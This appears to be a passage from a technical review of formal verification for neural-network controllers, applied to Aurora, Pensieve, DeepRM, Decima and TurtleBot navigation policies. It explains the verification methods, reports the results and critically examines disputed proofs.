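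An invariant settles the matter immediately. Eliyahu and colleagues define an invariant as a condition that holds in every initial state and still holds after every transition from a state that satisfies it. If no bad state satisfies the condition, the system is safe. For this system, x ≤ 2 works:

- Every initial state is at most 1, so it satisfies x ≤ 2.
- If x ≤ 2, then x − 2 is at most 0, so the next state is 0, which also satisfies x ≤ 2.
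- Every bad state is at least 5, so it does not satisfy x ≤ 2.

Only the second check involves the network, and it needs just one copy of it. Finding the condition is hard, and Amir and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do it in every case. k-induction doesn't require the user to supply such a condition, but its query is larger.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved about Aurora

Because every state is initial, k-induction adds nothing to the proof of Aurora's safety property. It helps with liveness, where a long run of non-good states is a violation only if it continues forever.

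Amir and colleagues report two proofs. The first, which is disputed, is that Aurora eventually raises its rate if excellent network conditions persist. The liveness query for this property was UNSAT with k = 2 after a few seconds. As they describe it, the result means that Aurora never holds or lowers its rate twice in a row under these conditions.

The other proof concerns eventual decrease. With k = 5, the query was UNSAT after about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer, so under heavy loss and low delay Aurora never makes five consecutive decisions that hold or raise its rate. This result also settles the loop queries that had timed out in the earlier study. A sender stuck in a loop of non-good states could repeat it, producing five such states in a row. The proof therefore excludes these loops at every length, although its query is shorter than the ones that had exceeded 24 hours.

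If whiRL 2.0 raised k one step at a time, as its procedure prescribes, the query with k = 4 must have been SAT. In that case, Aurora can make four wrong decisions in a row, at least in the model, where the traffic may respond in any way the window allows. The proof is consistent with the earlier study's violation of next-step decrease, because a single wrong decision refutes that safety property but not one that allows up to four in a row.

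The guarantee applies only while all ten entries of the window lie in the stated ranges. If every tenth sending ratio is 1.9 and the rest are far above 2, each window contains an entry below 2, so every state counts as good, whatever Aurora does. The proof would not rule out Aurora continuing to raise its rate on such a connection.

Verification becomes harder when more of the inputs can vary widely, even for a single decision. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), the verifier α,β-CROWN timed out after ten minutes on all three Aurora controllers when checking an automatically generated specification. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Zangooei, Weil and colleagues proved three newer single-decision properties over 70% of each input's range but found violations of all three over the full range.

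### Searching for the bound at which a property fails

Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledged that thresholds such as 1.01 for the latency ratio are somewhat arbitrary, and suggested computing the conditions under which a property holds instead of guessing them. whiRL 2.0 does a version of this by binary search, calling the verifier once for each value it tries.

One search measures the worst wrong decision under excellent conditions. The user chooses a tolerance ε, which lets latency gradients range from −ε to ε and latency ratios from 1 to 1 + ε, while all sending ratios equal 1. The verifier checks whether the output can be as low as some value c. The search then lowers c if the output can be that low and raises it otherwise.

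Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest possible output is −3 and that the search starts between −16 and 0. The verifier returns UNSAT for −8 and −4, SAT for −2 and −3, and UNSAT for −3.5. If the user asked for a precision of 1, the search stops there, because −3 is possible and −3.5 is not. The rate formula then implies that Aurora never cuts its rate by more than about 8% in one step under excellent conditions. This bound is useful when Aurora fails to satisfy the ideal property of never lowering its rate under these conditions.

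The other search varies the inputs instead. It keeps the same latency ranges and looks for the level of loss at which Aurora reliably backs off. The user sets an upper limit P for the sending ratio, and the search looks for a lower limit L such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios lie between L and P. For example, if P = 9 and the verifier finds a wrong decision for the range from 5 to 9 but none for 6 to 9, the search returns 6. Binary search works here because narrowing a range never adds counterexamples.

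The algorithm as printed has a small gap. If every query is SAT, it returns P without checking whether Aurora lowers its rate when all ten ratios equal P. One more call to the verifier would fix this.

Both searches finish within seconds. This made it practical for Amir and colleagues to compare several Auroras, which they trained on the same data until the average reward was close to that of the original. The networks turned out to respond to loss in different ways:

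- In some, wrong decisions depended on how much the loss varied. They occurred only if the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest, so these networks handled steady loss correctly.
- In others, the absolute level mattered. These networks always lowered the rate if all sending ratios lay between 1 and some value M, but not if the range extended slightly above M.

An engineer choosing among these networks by average reward would have had no reason to prefer one over another. But on a connection with steady, very heavy loss, a network of the first kind would back off, while one of the second kind might not. This difference is probably the most useful finding of the bound search.

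Amir and colleagues call these bounds invariants, but they differ from an invariant such as x ≤ 2 in the example above. That condition is false in many states, and proving it means showing that no run from an initial state reaches one of them. The paper's own definition similarly divides the states into two sets, with all initial states in the first, all bad states in the second, and no transition from the first to the second. In Aurora every state is initial, so the second set would have to be empty and the division would exclude no states.

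The network's weights alone guarantee that a bound such as "the output stays above −3.5 under excellent conditions" holds in every state. Every transition therefore preserves it trivially. It is a one-step property, and its proof involves no reasoning about runs.

### A violation and a proof of the same property

Eliyahu and colleagues report that Aurora violates eventual increase, but Amir and colleagues report a proof of the property "as formulated in" that earlier study. If both results concern the same network and the same property, one must be wrong. Every state in the reported loop has excellent conditions and an output of 0 or less, so any two consecutive states satisfy the liveness query for k = 2, and that query should have returned SAT.

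The later paper may have proved eventual change and described it as eventual increase. It presents its two proofs as settling liveness properties that the original whiRL had been unable to verify. In the earlier study, the unsettled properties were eventual change and eventual decrease, since whiRL had already refuted eventual increase. The numbering is also consistent with this explanation, because eventual change was property 1 in the earlier paper and the disputed result is property 1 in the later one.

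The later paper explicitly requires positive outputs, which counts against this explanation. The appendix to a longer version, *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), also writes the condition as "output > 0", so a simple slip would have had to go uncorrected in both places.

Amir and colleagues listed eventual change and eventual increase as separate properties in slides they presented in October 2021, so they knew the two were different. The slides put k = 2 beside eventual increase and k = 1 beside next-step decrease, and elsewhere describe next-step decrease as violated. Eliyahu and colleagues found violations of the two properties at these same values of k. But the disputed proof also uses k = 2, so the k = 2 in the slides could refer to either the violation or the proof.

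The two studies may also have used different networks. The original Aurora had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues give only the total, 48, whereas Amir and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of 48, which could be a loose description of the same network. If the networks were different, both results could be correct, because separately trained Auroras with similar rewards can behave differently.

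Some of the trained Auroras in the comparison always lowered their rate when all sending ratios lay between 1 and M. Taken literally, this range includes windows in which every ratio is exactly 1, which indicates excellent conditions. Such a network would lower its rate forever on an idle link, as in the reported violation, so it would fail eventual increase but satisfy eventual change.

Later work confirms that some Auroras make this kind of wrong decision. One of the test cases in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) is an Aurora that lowers its rate under nearly perfect conditions. That does not show whether the decreases continue forever, as they must to violate eventual increase.

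An error in one of the encodings is also possible. The most direct check would be to run the network from the later study on the states of the reported loop. If its outputs for those states are 0 or negative, the proof cannot be about eventual increase for that network. The public record of the code, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), lists the original experiments among its contents, but its description does not specify the network or the output condition.

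Whether Aurora satisfies eventual increase is still unsettled. But unless there was an encoding error, the disputed proof establishes eventual change on either reading, at least for the network that Amir and colleagues used. The query for eventual increase includes 0 among the unwanted outputs, so an UNSAT answer also proves eventual change. The proof of eventual decrease is not in dispute, since the earlier study found no violation of that property.

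## Pensieve: checking a learned video streaming controller on short videos

Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, making one decision every few seconds until the video ends. A bounded search can therefore cover a whole run if the video is short, whereas a connection under congestion control can stay open indefinitely. Eliyahu and colleagues ran such a search for videos of up to 36 seconds. They found that Pensieve can stay at the lowest quality on a fast connection, but found no corresponding fault on slow connections. Amir and colleagues later reported a proof for slow connections, though it covers much less than its description suggests.

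### How Pensieve chooses a bitrate

Streaming services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. The player downloads the chunks one by one and keeps the unwatched ones in a buffer. If the buffer runs empty before the next chunk arrives, playback stalls, which engineers call rebuffering. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, introduced the system and tested it on a video of 48 chunks, each about four seconds long, with six bitrates:

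| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | Picture format | Approximate chunk size (megabits) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240p | 1.2 |
| 750 | 360p | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | 480p | 4.8 |
| 1,850 | 720p | 7.4 |
| 2,850 | 1080p | 11.4 |
| 4,300 | 1440p | 17.2 |

The network has 25 inputs:

- the bitrate of the last chunk
- the number of seconds of video in the buffer
- the download times of the last eight chunks
- the throughput during each of those eight downloads
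- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates
- the number of chunks left

Pensieve outputs a probability for each bitrate. Eliyahu and colleagues used a deterministic version that always takes the most probable one. Softmax, the function that produces the probabilities, contains exponentials, which a piecewise-linear verifier cannot handle. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska point out in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* that softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so comparing those inputs is enough to identify the most probable bitrate.

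Training rewards high bitrates and penalizes stalls and changes of quality. In the simplest score that Mao and colleagues consider, each chunk adds its bitrate in megabits per second, and each second of stalling subtracts 4.3 points, as much as a chunk at the highest bitrate adds.

### From one chunk to the next

In an initial state, the player has downloaded one chunk at the default bitrate, the second lowest, and the other seven places in each history contain 0. whiRL's transition relation then imposes four conditions:

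- Both histories shift by one place to admit a new entry.
- The number of chunks left falls by one.
- The last bitrate equals the network's previous choice.
- The size of the last chunk, as reflected by its throughput, also matches that choice.

This list contains no rule for the buffer, although Kazak and colleagues had included the buffer in their description of how a streaming state changes. In Mao and colleagues' simulator, the buffer loses the download time, but never falls below zero, and then gains the length of the new chunk:

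new buffer = max(0, old buffer − download time) + 4

Without this rule, the verifier can let the buffer jump from 4 to 50 seconds after a single chunk, so a counterexample needs to be replayed. The omission doesn't matter on a slow connection, because if every download takes more than four seconds, a buffer of 4 seconds always drains to 0 and returns to 4, which is the value that the property for slow connections prescribes.

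The number of remaining chunks falls at every step, so no state can recur. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore checked bounded liveness instead of searching for loops. A violation is a run in which all k decisions are bad. Amir and colleagues classify the same requirements as safety properties, because every video ends after finitely many steps.

The number of chunks left can also influence the network's choice. *Learning in situ* (2019) describes a live-streaming deployment of Pensieve in which the researchers set the total to 43,200 chunks, or 24 hours of video, so that the countdown would not run out while someone was watching. Results about a video with eight chunks left may not apply to such a deployment.

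### Results for videos of 12 to 36 seconds

Eliyahu and colleagues checked two properties. On a fast connection, where every chunk arrives in less than four seconds and the buffer holds at least four seconds of video, Pensieve should not choose the lowest bitrate every time. On a slow connection, where every chunk takes more than four seconds and the buffer holds only four seconds of video, it should not choose a higher bitrate every time.

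They tested every k from 2 to 8. Each k corresponds to a video of k + 1 chunks whose first chunk has already arrived, so the videos last 12 to 36 seconds. The queries took a few seconds for k = 2 and about an hour for k = 8. For fast connections, whiRL found a violation at every k, in which Pensieve downloaded every chunk after the first at the lowest bitrate. For slow connections, it found no violations.

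For k = 8, the second result means only that at least one of the eight decisions is the lowest bitrate, so a policy that requested the highest bitrate for the other seven chunks would pass. The query for k = 2 is stricter, since at least one of two decisions must be the lowest. If that query had also covered the opening of longer videos, it would have settled every larger k, because any longer run of decisions that avoids the lowest bitrate begins with two that do. The larger values of k add information only if each query is about a video of a different length.

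The definition of a fast connection is also loose. Suppose chunks at the lowest bitrate arrive in 3.9 seconds, a throughput of about 0.31 megabits per second. A chunk at the next bitrate up would then take almost ten seconds, and with four seconds in the buffer, playback would stall for more than five. The lowest bitrate is the right choice here but counts as bad under the property. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, the inputs in their counterexamples did show that higher bitrates were possible. Requiring a minimum throughput in the query would have guaranteed this.

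As with Aurora, they suspect that the reward function explains the results. A heavy penalty for rebuffering would make the network cautious on slow connections but give it too little reward for using a fast one. Very early in its ten training episodes, the network learned the property that held, which fits this explanation. They suggest rewarding the use of available bandwidth more strongly.

The penalty is probably not the whole explanation, at least under the simple score. A chunk at the lowest bitrate earns 4 points less than one at the highest, which is almost as much as a second of stalling takes off the score, so the score already favours higher bitrates when there is no risk of a stall. The short videos may be part of the cause. If the network was trained only on the 48-chunk video, its training never included a mostly empty history with eight or fewer chunks left, because the history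 is full by the time 40 chunks remain. In that case, training on videos of different lengths might help more than changing the reward.

### Why throughput and download time are hard to encode together

The two histories describe the same downloads, so each throughput multiplied by its download time should equal the chunk's size. Without this constraint, the verifier could combine a download time of 5 seconds with a throughput of 10 megabits per second, implying a 50-megabit chunk, almost three times the largest size in the table. But Marabou cannot handle a product of two unknowns. For a 3-megabit chunk, the throughput is 0.75 megabits per second at a download time of 4 seconds, 0.4 at 7.5 and 0.2 at 15, and these three points do not lie on a straight line.

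Once the download time is fixed at 5 seconds, the throughput is the size divided by 5, which is linear. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore fixed one of the two quantities in each query, as Kazak and colleagues had done. Fixing it probably also helps explain how they reached k = 8. Eight copies of Pensieve have 3,072 neurons in total, whereas one of the Aurora queries timed out at nine copies, which have only 432. With the download times fixed, many of Pensieve's remaining inputs are constants or follow from the network's own choices, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to search.

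Each proof covers only one download time, so proofs for 5.0 and 5.1 seconds don't cover 5.05 seconds, where a ReLU network's output can have a narrow spike. Checking short intervals instead of single values would close these gaps. If a 3-megabit chunk takes between 5.0 and 5.1 seconds to download, its throughput is between 0.588 and 0.6 megabits per second. A query could allow every combination of download time and throughput in these ranges, including impossible ones, and the next query could start at 5.1 seconds.

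One can also leave out the relation between throughput and download time, as Zangooei and colleagues do when they raise the throughput and keep the download times unchanged. Counterexamples may then describe situations that can't occur in practice, but proofs remain valid. Dethise and colleagues proved that one of Pensieve's six bitrates is never the most probable choice, whatever the input. This result doesn't need the relation, since it holds for impossible combinations of throughput and download time as well as real ones.

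Newer tools may make these workarounds less necessary. Ladner and colleagues describe a query format that can express the product directly, but a verifier still has to solve the resulting non-linear query. To avoid the problem, Eliyahu and colleagues recommend designing networks without inputs that depend so closely on each other.

### The later proof for slow connections

Amir and colleagues returned to slow connections with k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. They report a proof with k = 1, after about 20 minutes of computation and under assumptions they call realistic. Their appendix gives the conditions:

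- The last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate.
- The buffer holds 4 seconds.
- All eight download times equal the same value, which ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1.
- Each throughput equals a chunk's resolution divided by the download time.
- The number of chunks left can take any value in its range.

Under these conditions, the highest bitrate is never the network's top choice. Leaving the countdown free improves on the earlier search because the result no longer depends on how much of the video is left. The 15-second limit is also reasonable, since it corresponds to 0.2 megabits per second for a 3-megabit chunk, and Mao and colleagues used only network recordings that stayed above that rate.

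However, the property restricts each choice much less. In the earlier study, every bitrate above the lowest was a bad choice on a slow connection, but here only the highest is. A network that always chose 2,850 kilobits per second would pass. If the last 3-megabit chunk took 5 seconds to download, a chunk at that bitrate would take 19 seconds at the same throughput, and playback would stall for 15 of them. The new property is stricter only in that it applies to every decision it covers, instead of one in k.

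Amir and colleagues describe the property as requiring Pensieve to lower the bitrate in poor conditions, but the formula in the appendix does not require this. In the formula, the last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate, and the network may keep that bitrate or move up by as many as three levels.

The conditions also leave out most histories. They cover 111 download times, in steps of 0.1, and in each case all eight chunks took equally long. They don't cover a connection on which chunks take 5, 9 and then 6 seconds. Taken literally, they also exclude the first seven decisions of a video, when the histories still contain zeros. A footnote mentions initial states, so the actual queries may have handled this differently.

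The fixed last bitrate matters most for the claim about runs of any length. If the network chooses any bitrate other than the second-lowest, the proof does not cover the next state. Repeating the queries for all six possible last bitrates would remove this restriction. As the appendix states it, the result applies to certain single decisions and does not carry over from one to the next.

It also applies only to a player that always picks the most probable bitrate. A player that samples from the network's probabilities could still pick the highest bitrate in almost half of these decisions, because the network could give that bitrate a probability of 49% and another bitrate 51%.

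## DeepRM: proving one general property of a job scheduler

A computing cluster runs jobs for many users, and a scheduler decides when each job starts. DeepRM is a scheduler trained with reinforcement learning, and its network has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. Researchers checked it one decision at a time, and one of these checks proved a property that holds for every load on the cluster.

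### How DeepRM schedules jobs

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the system. Every job needs a fixed amount of CPU and memory for a fixed number of time steps, and once it has started, it runs to the end. The network's input is a picture made up of cells. It shows:

- which units of CPU and memory are taken in each of the next 20 time steps
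- how much CPU and memory each job in the queue needs, and for how long
- how many more jobs are waiting in a backlog behind the queue

The original DeepRM had a queue of ten jobs. The verification studies used a queue of five and a cluster with 10 units of CPU and 10 of memory. The cluster and the five jobs take up 2,400 cells, and a backlog of 60 places, as in the original, adds 60 more.

The network has six outputs, five for scheduling the jobs in the queue and one for waiting. Eliyahu and colleagues trained a deterministic version, which takes the action with the highest score. The scheduler can pick several jobs in the same time step, because time advances only when it chooses to wait or picks a job that does not fit.

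### Four properties of single decisions

The tests use two kinds of job. A small job needs one unit of CPU and one of memory for a single time step. A large job needs all ten units of both for 20 time steps. Kazak and colleagues formulated four safety properties with these jobs and checked them with Verily, and Eliyahu and colleagues checked the same four with whiRL:

| Property | Cluster in use | Queue | Unwanted decision | Verily | whiRL |
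|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | five small jobs | wait | violated | holds |
| 2 | 0% | one large job | wait | holds | violated |
| 3 | 100% | five small jobs | schedule a job | violated | violated |
| 4 | 100% | five large jobs | schedule a job | violated | violated |

whiRL needed only k = 1 and several seconds per property. The two tools disagree on properties 1 and 2, which is possible because they checked different networks. Kazak and colleagues used the network that DeepRM's developers had released, while Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own.

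The whiRL study also makes a mistake in reporting its result. It lists property 1 as the one that held, but then describes the proof as showing that a single large job on an empty cluster is always scheduled, which is property 2. That description may be left over from the Verily study, where property 2 was the one that held. Amir and colleagues also report that property 1 held in the whiRL study, and their own proof supports this. They did not return to property 2, so the whiRL study's result for that property is less certain.

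### Leaving the load open

Each of the four properties fixes the cluster's load. Amir and colleagues used whiRL 2.0's abstraction feature to remove this restriction, letting the verifier give the load fields any value in their range.

Suppose, for example, that a network scores waiting as ReLU(3u − 1.5), where u is the load from 0 to 1, and always scores job 1 as 1 and job 2 as 2. An engineer wants to know whether the network prefers each job to waiting at a load of 0.5.

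For job 2, the engineer can leave u as a variable. Waiting scores at most 1.5, at u = 1, so it always scores lower than job 2. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the preference holds at every load, including 0.5.

For job 1, the same approach gives a spurious counterexample. At u = 1, waiting scores 1.5, which is higher than job 1's score, so the query is SAT. But the engineer asked about a load of 0.5, where waiting scores 0 and job 1 scores higher, so the engineer has to go back to the narrower query.

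In the DeepRM query, the open fields give the use of the 10 CPU units and 10 memory units, and each can take any value from 0 to 1. The queue holds five identical jobs, either all small or all large. The verifier searched for an input on which waiting scores at least as high as scheduling job 2. Within seconds, it established that there is none, so with these queues the network scores scheduling job 2 higher than waiting at any load.

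The values in DeepRM's cluster picture show whether a unit is taken and also act as colours that tell jobs apart, so many different inputs describe the same 50% load. Kazak and colleagues found that some choices of these values can trigger bad decisions even if nothing else changes. Amir and colleagues' proof leaves these fields open to all values from 0 to 1, so no choice of colours in that range can reverse the preference for job 2. However, some fields occupy several cells of the input, and the proof covers every pattern of future bookings only if those cells can vary separately.

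Kazak and colleagues attributed the short running times of their queries to the many fixed inputs. But the general query, which leaves the utilisation inputs free, also took only seconds, so the network's small size is probably more important. Its 20 ReLUs allow at most about a million combinations of active and inactive neurons, however many inputs are free.

### One proof, three verdicts

Let s₂ be the score for scheduling job 2 and w the score for waiting. The proof shows that s₂ > w for any load when the queue holds five identical jobs. Three of the four verdicts follow:

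- **Property 1 holds.** A violation would need w to be the highest of the six scores, but s₂ is higher. This is true at a load of 50% and at any other.
- **Property 3 is false.** It requires w to be the highest score when the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting. Again s₂ is higher, so the network never waits in this situation.
- **Property 4 is false** for the same reason, with five large jobs.

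Property 2 is about a queue with only one job, so the proof does not apply to it.

The counterexamples that whiRL found for properties 3 and 4 could have been rare exceptions, with the network nearly always waiting when the cluster is full. The general proof rules this out by showing that every input matching the description of either property violates it.

Amir and colleagues conclude that the network is biased towards job 2, which is more than the proof shows. If job 1 scores 3, job 2 scores 2 and waiting scores 1, then s₂ > w, but the network schedules job 1. The proof does establish that the network never chooses to wait when the queue holds five identical jobs of either kind.

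The result also doesn't hold for every DeepRM network. Verily found a case where the released network waits at 50% load with five small jobs in the queue. Unless the two studies encoded the inputs differently, that network does not always prefer job 2 to waiting.

### Is refusing to wait a fault?

Amir and colleagues call the learned policy suboptimal because it may fail to wait when it should. In the simulator that Mao and colleagues describe, however, this does little harm. When the network picks a job, the simulator books it for the first time step at which enough resources are free. If the job doesn't fit anywhere in the 20 time steps shown in the picture, time moves on exactly as if the network had chosen to wait. A large job needs the whole cluster for all 20 steps, so picking one on a full cluster is the same as waiting. Picking a small job also has the same effect as waiting, unless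 there is room to book it for later.

Training in such a simulator does little to teach the network the difference. On a full cluster with five large jobs in the queue, all six actions lead to the same next state and the same reward. The violations of properties 3 and 4 would matter in a system that starts the chosen job immediately without checking that it fits, but a simple check outside the network would prevent it from starting jobs that don't fit.

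The test jobs also differ from those in Mao and colleagues' training workload, where each job needs 25% to 50% of one resource and 5% to 10% of the other, and lasts at most 15 steps. The small test jobs need 10% of both resources, and the large ones need 100% of both for 20 steps, so neither could occur in that workload. If the verified network was trained on a similar workload, the proof covers its behavior on jobs unlike any in its training.

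### Why one step was enough

The DeepRM results each needed only one step. Amir and colleagues used k-induction for Aurora and Pensieve but not for DeepRM. The general property compares two scores for the same input, and the query covers all inputs of the stated kind, so it doesn't matter how the cluster got into that situation. Zangooei and colleagues make the same point about their own single-step properties, which cover every sequence of events that leads into the range they check.

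A one-step counterexample can still be misleading if no run ever reaches it. For properties 3 and 4, the general proof removes this worry too. Every input that fits the description is a violation, so a run that reaches any of them violates the property.

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote a transition relation for DeepRM, but with k = 1 the verifier never uses it. They describe the queue as staying the same after the network waits, whereas in Mao and colleagues' simulator, new jobs can arrive then and fill any empty places. A proof over several steps that relied on this relation could therefore miss real runs.

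Property 2 shows that even a fault that lasts forever can be visible in a single state. Holding back a large job is not clearly wrong at first sight. Mao and colleagues found that in 23.4% of time steps at a load of 110%, DeepRM held back jobs that would have fitted. These were almost always long jobs, and holding them back kept room for short ones. Training minimizes slowdown, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion, divided by its duration. Delaying a large 20-step job by one step adds 0.05 to its slowdown. But if the large job starts and a one-step job arrives one step later, the small job has to wait 19 steps, which adds 19 to its slowdown.

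However, suppose that the cluster is empty, the large job is the only one in the queue and no others arrive. If the network waits and its input contains nothing that counts time, the next input is the same, so it waits again and the job never starts. In that case, the one-step violation of property 2 is also a single-state loop, like the one Verily looked for in Custard.

### A scheduler that does need several steps

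Longer runs are necessary when a fault lies in a combination of decisions. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in Decima, a learned scheduler for jobs with several stages, some of which have to finish before others can start. They asked whether users can get their jobs scheduled sooner by overstating how much work the jobs involve. A false description can change an early decision about somebody else's job, which changes the choices available later, so checking only the first decision would miss the later effects.

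The property is that if Decima would not schedule a job within five decisions when its owner is honest, it should still not do so when the owner overstates the work in the job's ready-to-run stages by up to ten times. Wu and colleagues tested this on 55 starting situations that they selected to be difficult. When the tool encoded the whole network again for each decision, it exceeded the two-hour limit in 15 of them. Only a few jobs change between two decisions, and when the tool re-encoded only those jobs, it finished all 55 situations, averaging about 19 minutes each.

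They also tried a looser encoding that describes only the current decision and leaves out the constraints from earlier ones. It was faster, at about six minutes on average, but it didn't rule out false descriptions that could not have led to the earlier decisions. As a result, the search explored impossible sequences of decisions in 30 of the 55 situations. In one situation, it explored 203 sequences when only two were possible.

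Of those 30 situations, the exact encoding proved the property in 22 and found a real violation in the other 8. The looser encoding proved it in 19 and could not confirm any violation. The property forbids scheduling the job at any of the five decisions, so some of the eight violations may already occur at the first. But the exact encoding's three additional proofs depended on linking the steps, because the looser encoding checked the same decisions without those links and could not prove the property.

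## TurtleBot: collisions and endless turning in robot navigation without a map

A mobile robot can fail in a single step, by driving into an obstacle, or over many steps, by turning endlessly on the spot. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked 780 trained policies for both faults. All of them had done well in training, but 778 failed at least one check. This study used the verifier to choose among many networks, whereas the studies of Pensieve and DeepRM mainly looked for faults in one.

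### The robot and its policies

The TurtleBot 3 is a wheeled research robot less than 20 centimetres long, wide and high. Its task is to reach a target without a map of the arena. It receives the target's direction and distance, but it can detect obstacles only with its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. In this study, the lidar gave seven readings, 30° apart, from directly left to directly right, with a range of one metre.

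The policy network has nine inputs: the seven readings and the angle and distance to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three outputs, which score the actions "forward", "left" and "right". The robot takes the action with the highest score, moving forward 5 centimetres or turning 30° on the spot. Earlier work on the same task used layers of 64 neurons and five actions. Amir and colleagues chose the smallest layers that performed as well, to make verification faster.

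The reward at each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, plus 1 for reaching the target or minus 1 for a collision. Each step's reward counted 1% less than the one before, so a robot that turned on the spot forever would lose only 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 points in total, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision. It would also miss the reward for reaching the target, but the small penalty may partly explain why so many policies learned to turn endlessly.

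Amir and colleagues used three training algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term value of each action, while Reinforce directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action. PPO also adjusts these probabilities, but it uses a second network to evaluate the results and limits how much the policy can change in one update. They trained with each algorithm from 52 random starting points and saved five snapshots of each run, which gave 260 policies per algorithm. They kept only policies with a success rate of at least 96% during training. Reinforce and PPO policies sample actions from these probabilities, so for verification they made these policies always take the top-scoring action.

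### Three ways to hit an obstacle

Each collision query covers one decision, under these conditions:

- one sensor reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres
- the other six read between 0.2 and 1 metre
- the target is at least 0.2 metres away, in any direction
- "forward" gets the highest score

The short reading is the one straight ahead in the forward-collision query, and the one 30° to the left or right in the left-collision and right-collision queries.

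The limits come from the robot's dimensions. The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, so no obstacle can be closer to it than 0.135 metres, and one step forward covers another 0.05 metres. Readings of at least 0.2 metres on the other sensors mean the robot has room to turn, so it always has a better option than driving ahead.

A flat wall 0.18 metres in front of the robot meets these conditions. The beams at 30° hit it at 0.18 ÷ cos 30° ≈ 0.21 metres and those at 60° at 0.36 metres, while the two side beams miss it. A counterexample can therefore involve an ordinary obstacle, although the query also allows strange arrangements. Without a map, the robot could meet any combination of readings, so the queries need neither an initial condition nor a transition relation.

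A single step forward may not cause a collision with an obstacle off to one side. For example, an obstacle 0.185 metres away at 30° is still about 0.144 metres away after one step. The appendix therefore says the collision happens within at most two steps, though the query contains only the first decision.

### How a turn becomes a shift of the readings

Endless turning takes several decisions, so the verifier needs to know how the readings change from one step to the next. Amir and colleagues made this easy by matching the spacing of the sensors to the turning angle. Suppose the robot turns right and then left, with these invented readings in metres:

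| | 90° left | 60° left | 30° left | Ahead | 30° right | 60° right | 90° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| After turning right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After turning left again | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

After the right turn, the obstacle that was 0.3 metres straight ahead is still 0.3 metres away, but 30° to the left. Six of the seven readings move over by one place, and only the 0.6 is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30°. This is like the sliding window in Aurora, except that it slides over directions instead of time. If the robot turned by 20°, the new beams would fall between the old ones, and the old readings would not determine any of the new ones. Policies for robots with other turning angles can get stuck too, so the match between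 the turning angle and the beam spacing does not cause the loops.

To find an alternating loop, the solver searches two joined copies of the network for readings at which the first outputs "right" and the second outputs "left". These turns return the robot to its starting position with the same inputs, so a deterministic policy repeats them forever. The two copies have 18 inputs, but because turning shifts the obstacle readings, only ten numbers are free: eight obstacle distances, the angle to the target and the distance to it.

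A full turn takes 360° ÷ 30° = 12 steps, so the queries for endless left or right turning join 12 copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. All 12 copies must output the same turn. Their 108 inputs reduce to 14 free numbers because there are only 12 directions around the robot. In all the loop queries, every reading is at least 0.2 metres, so the robot has room to drive forward but still turns.

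These queries cover every way the robot can get stuck on the spot. The policy has no memory, so while the robot stays in one place and nothing around it moves, it makes the same choice each time it faces a given direction. If it always turns the same way, it goes round in full circles. Otherwise, it eventually reaches a direction from which it turns back to the previous one. There it makes the same turn as before, so it alternates between the two directions.

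When the robot drives forward 5 centimetres, its beams hit different parts of the obstacles, and the new readings depend on shapes that the old readings did not capture. Without a map to supply those shapes, the verifier would have to allow almost any new readings, and obstacles could vanish or appear from one step to the next. Amir and colleagues therefore left out loops that include a forward step. A robot that circles a table forever would pass all their tests, so passing does not prove that the robot ever reaches its target.

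### Two policies out of 780

Marabou ran 4,680 queries, one for each of the six properties on each of the 780 policies, with a limit of 12 hours per query. The table shows how many of the 260 policies per algorithm violated each property.

| Property | Steps | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Forward collision | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Right collision | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
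| Alternating loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left turn | 12 | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Endless right turn | 12 | 56 | 120 | 30 |

At least one collision property failed for 752 policies: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Of the remaining 28, 26 failed a loop property. The two that passed both kinds of test came from PPO. Testing for both faults makes sense because a policy that only turned would pass every collision test, and one that always drove forward would pass every loop test.

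PPO did best on collisions, but its policies were more likely than Reinforce's to get stuck alternating between left and right turns. For full turns, more than a quarter of the queries timed out, so the comparison covers only those that returned an answer. Violations made up 44.8% of these for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. Of Reinforce's 125 violations, 120 were turns to the right.

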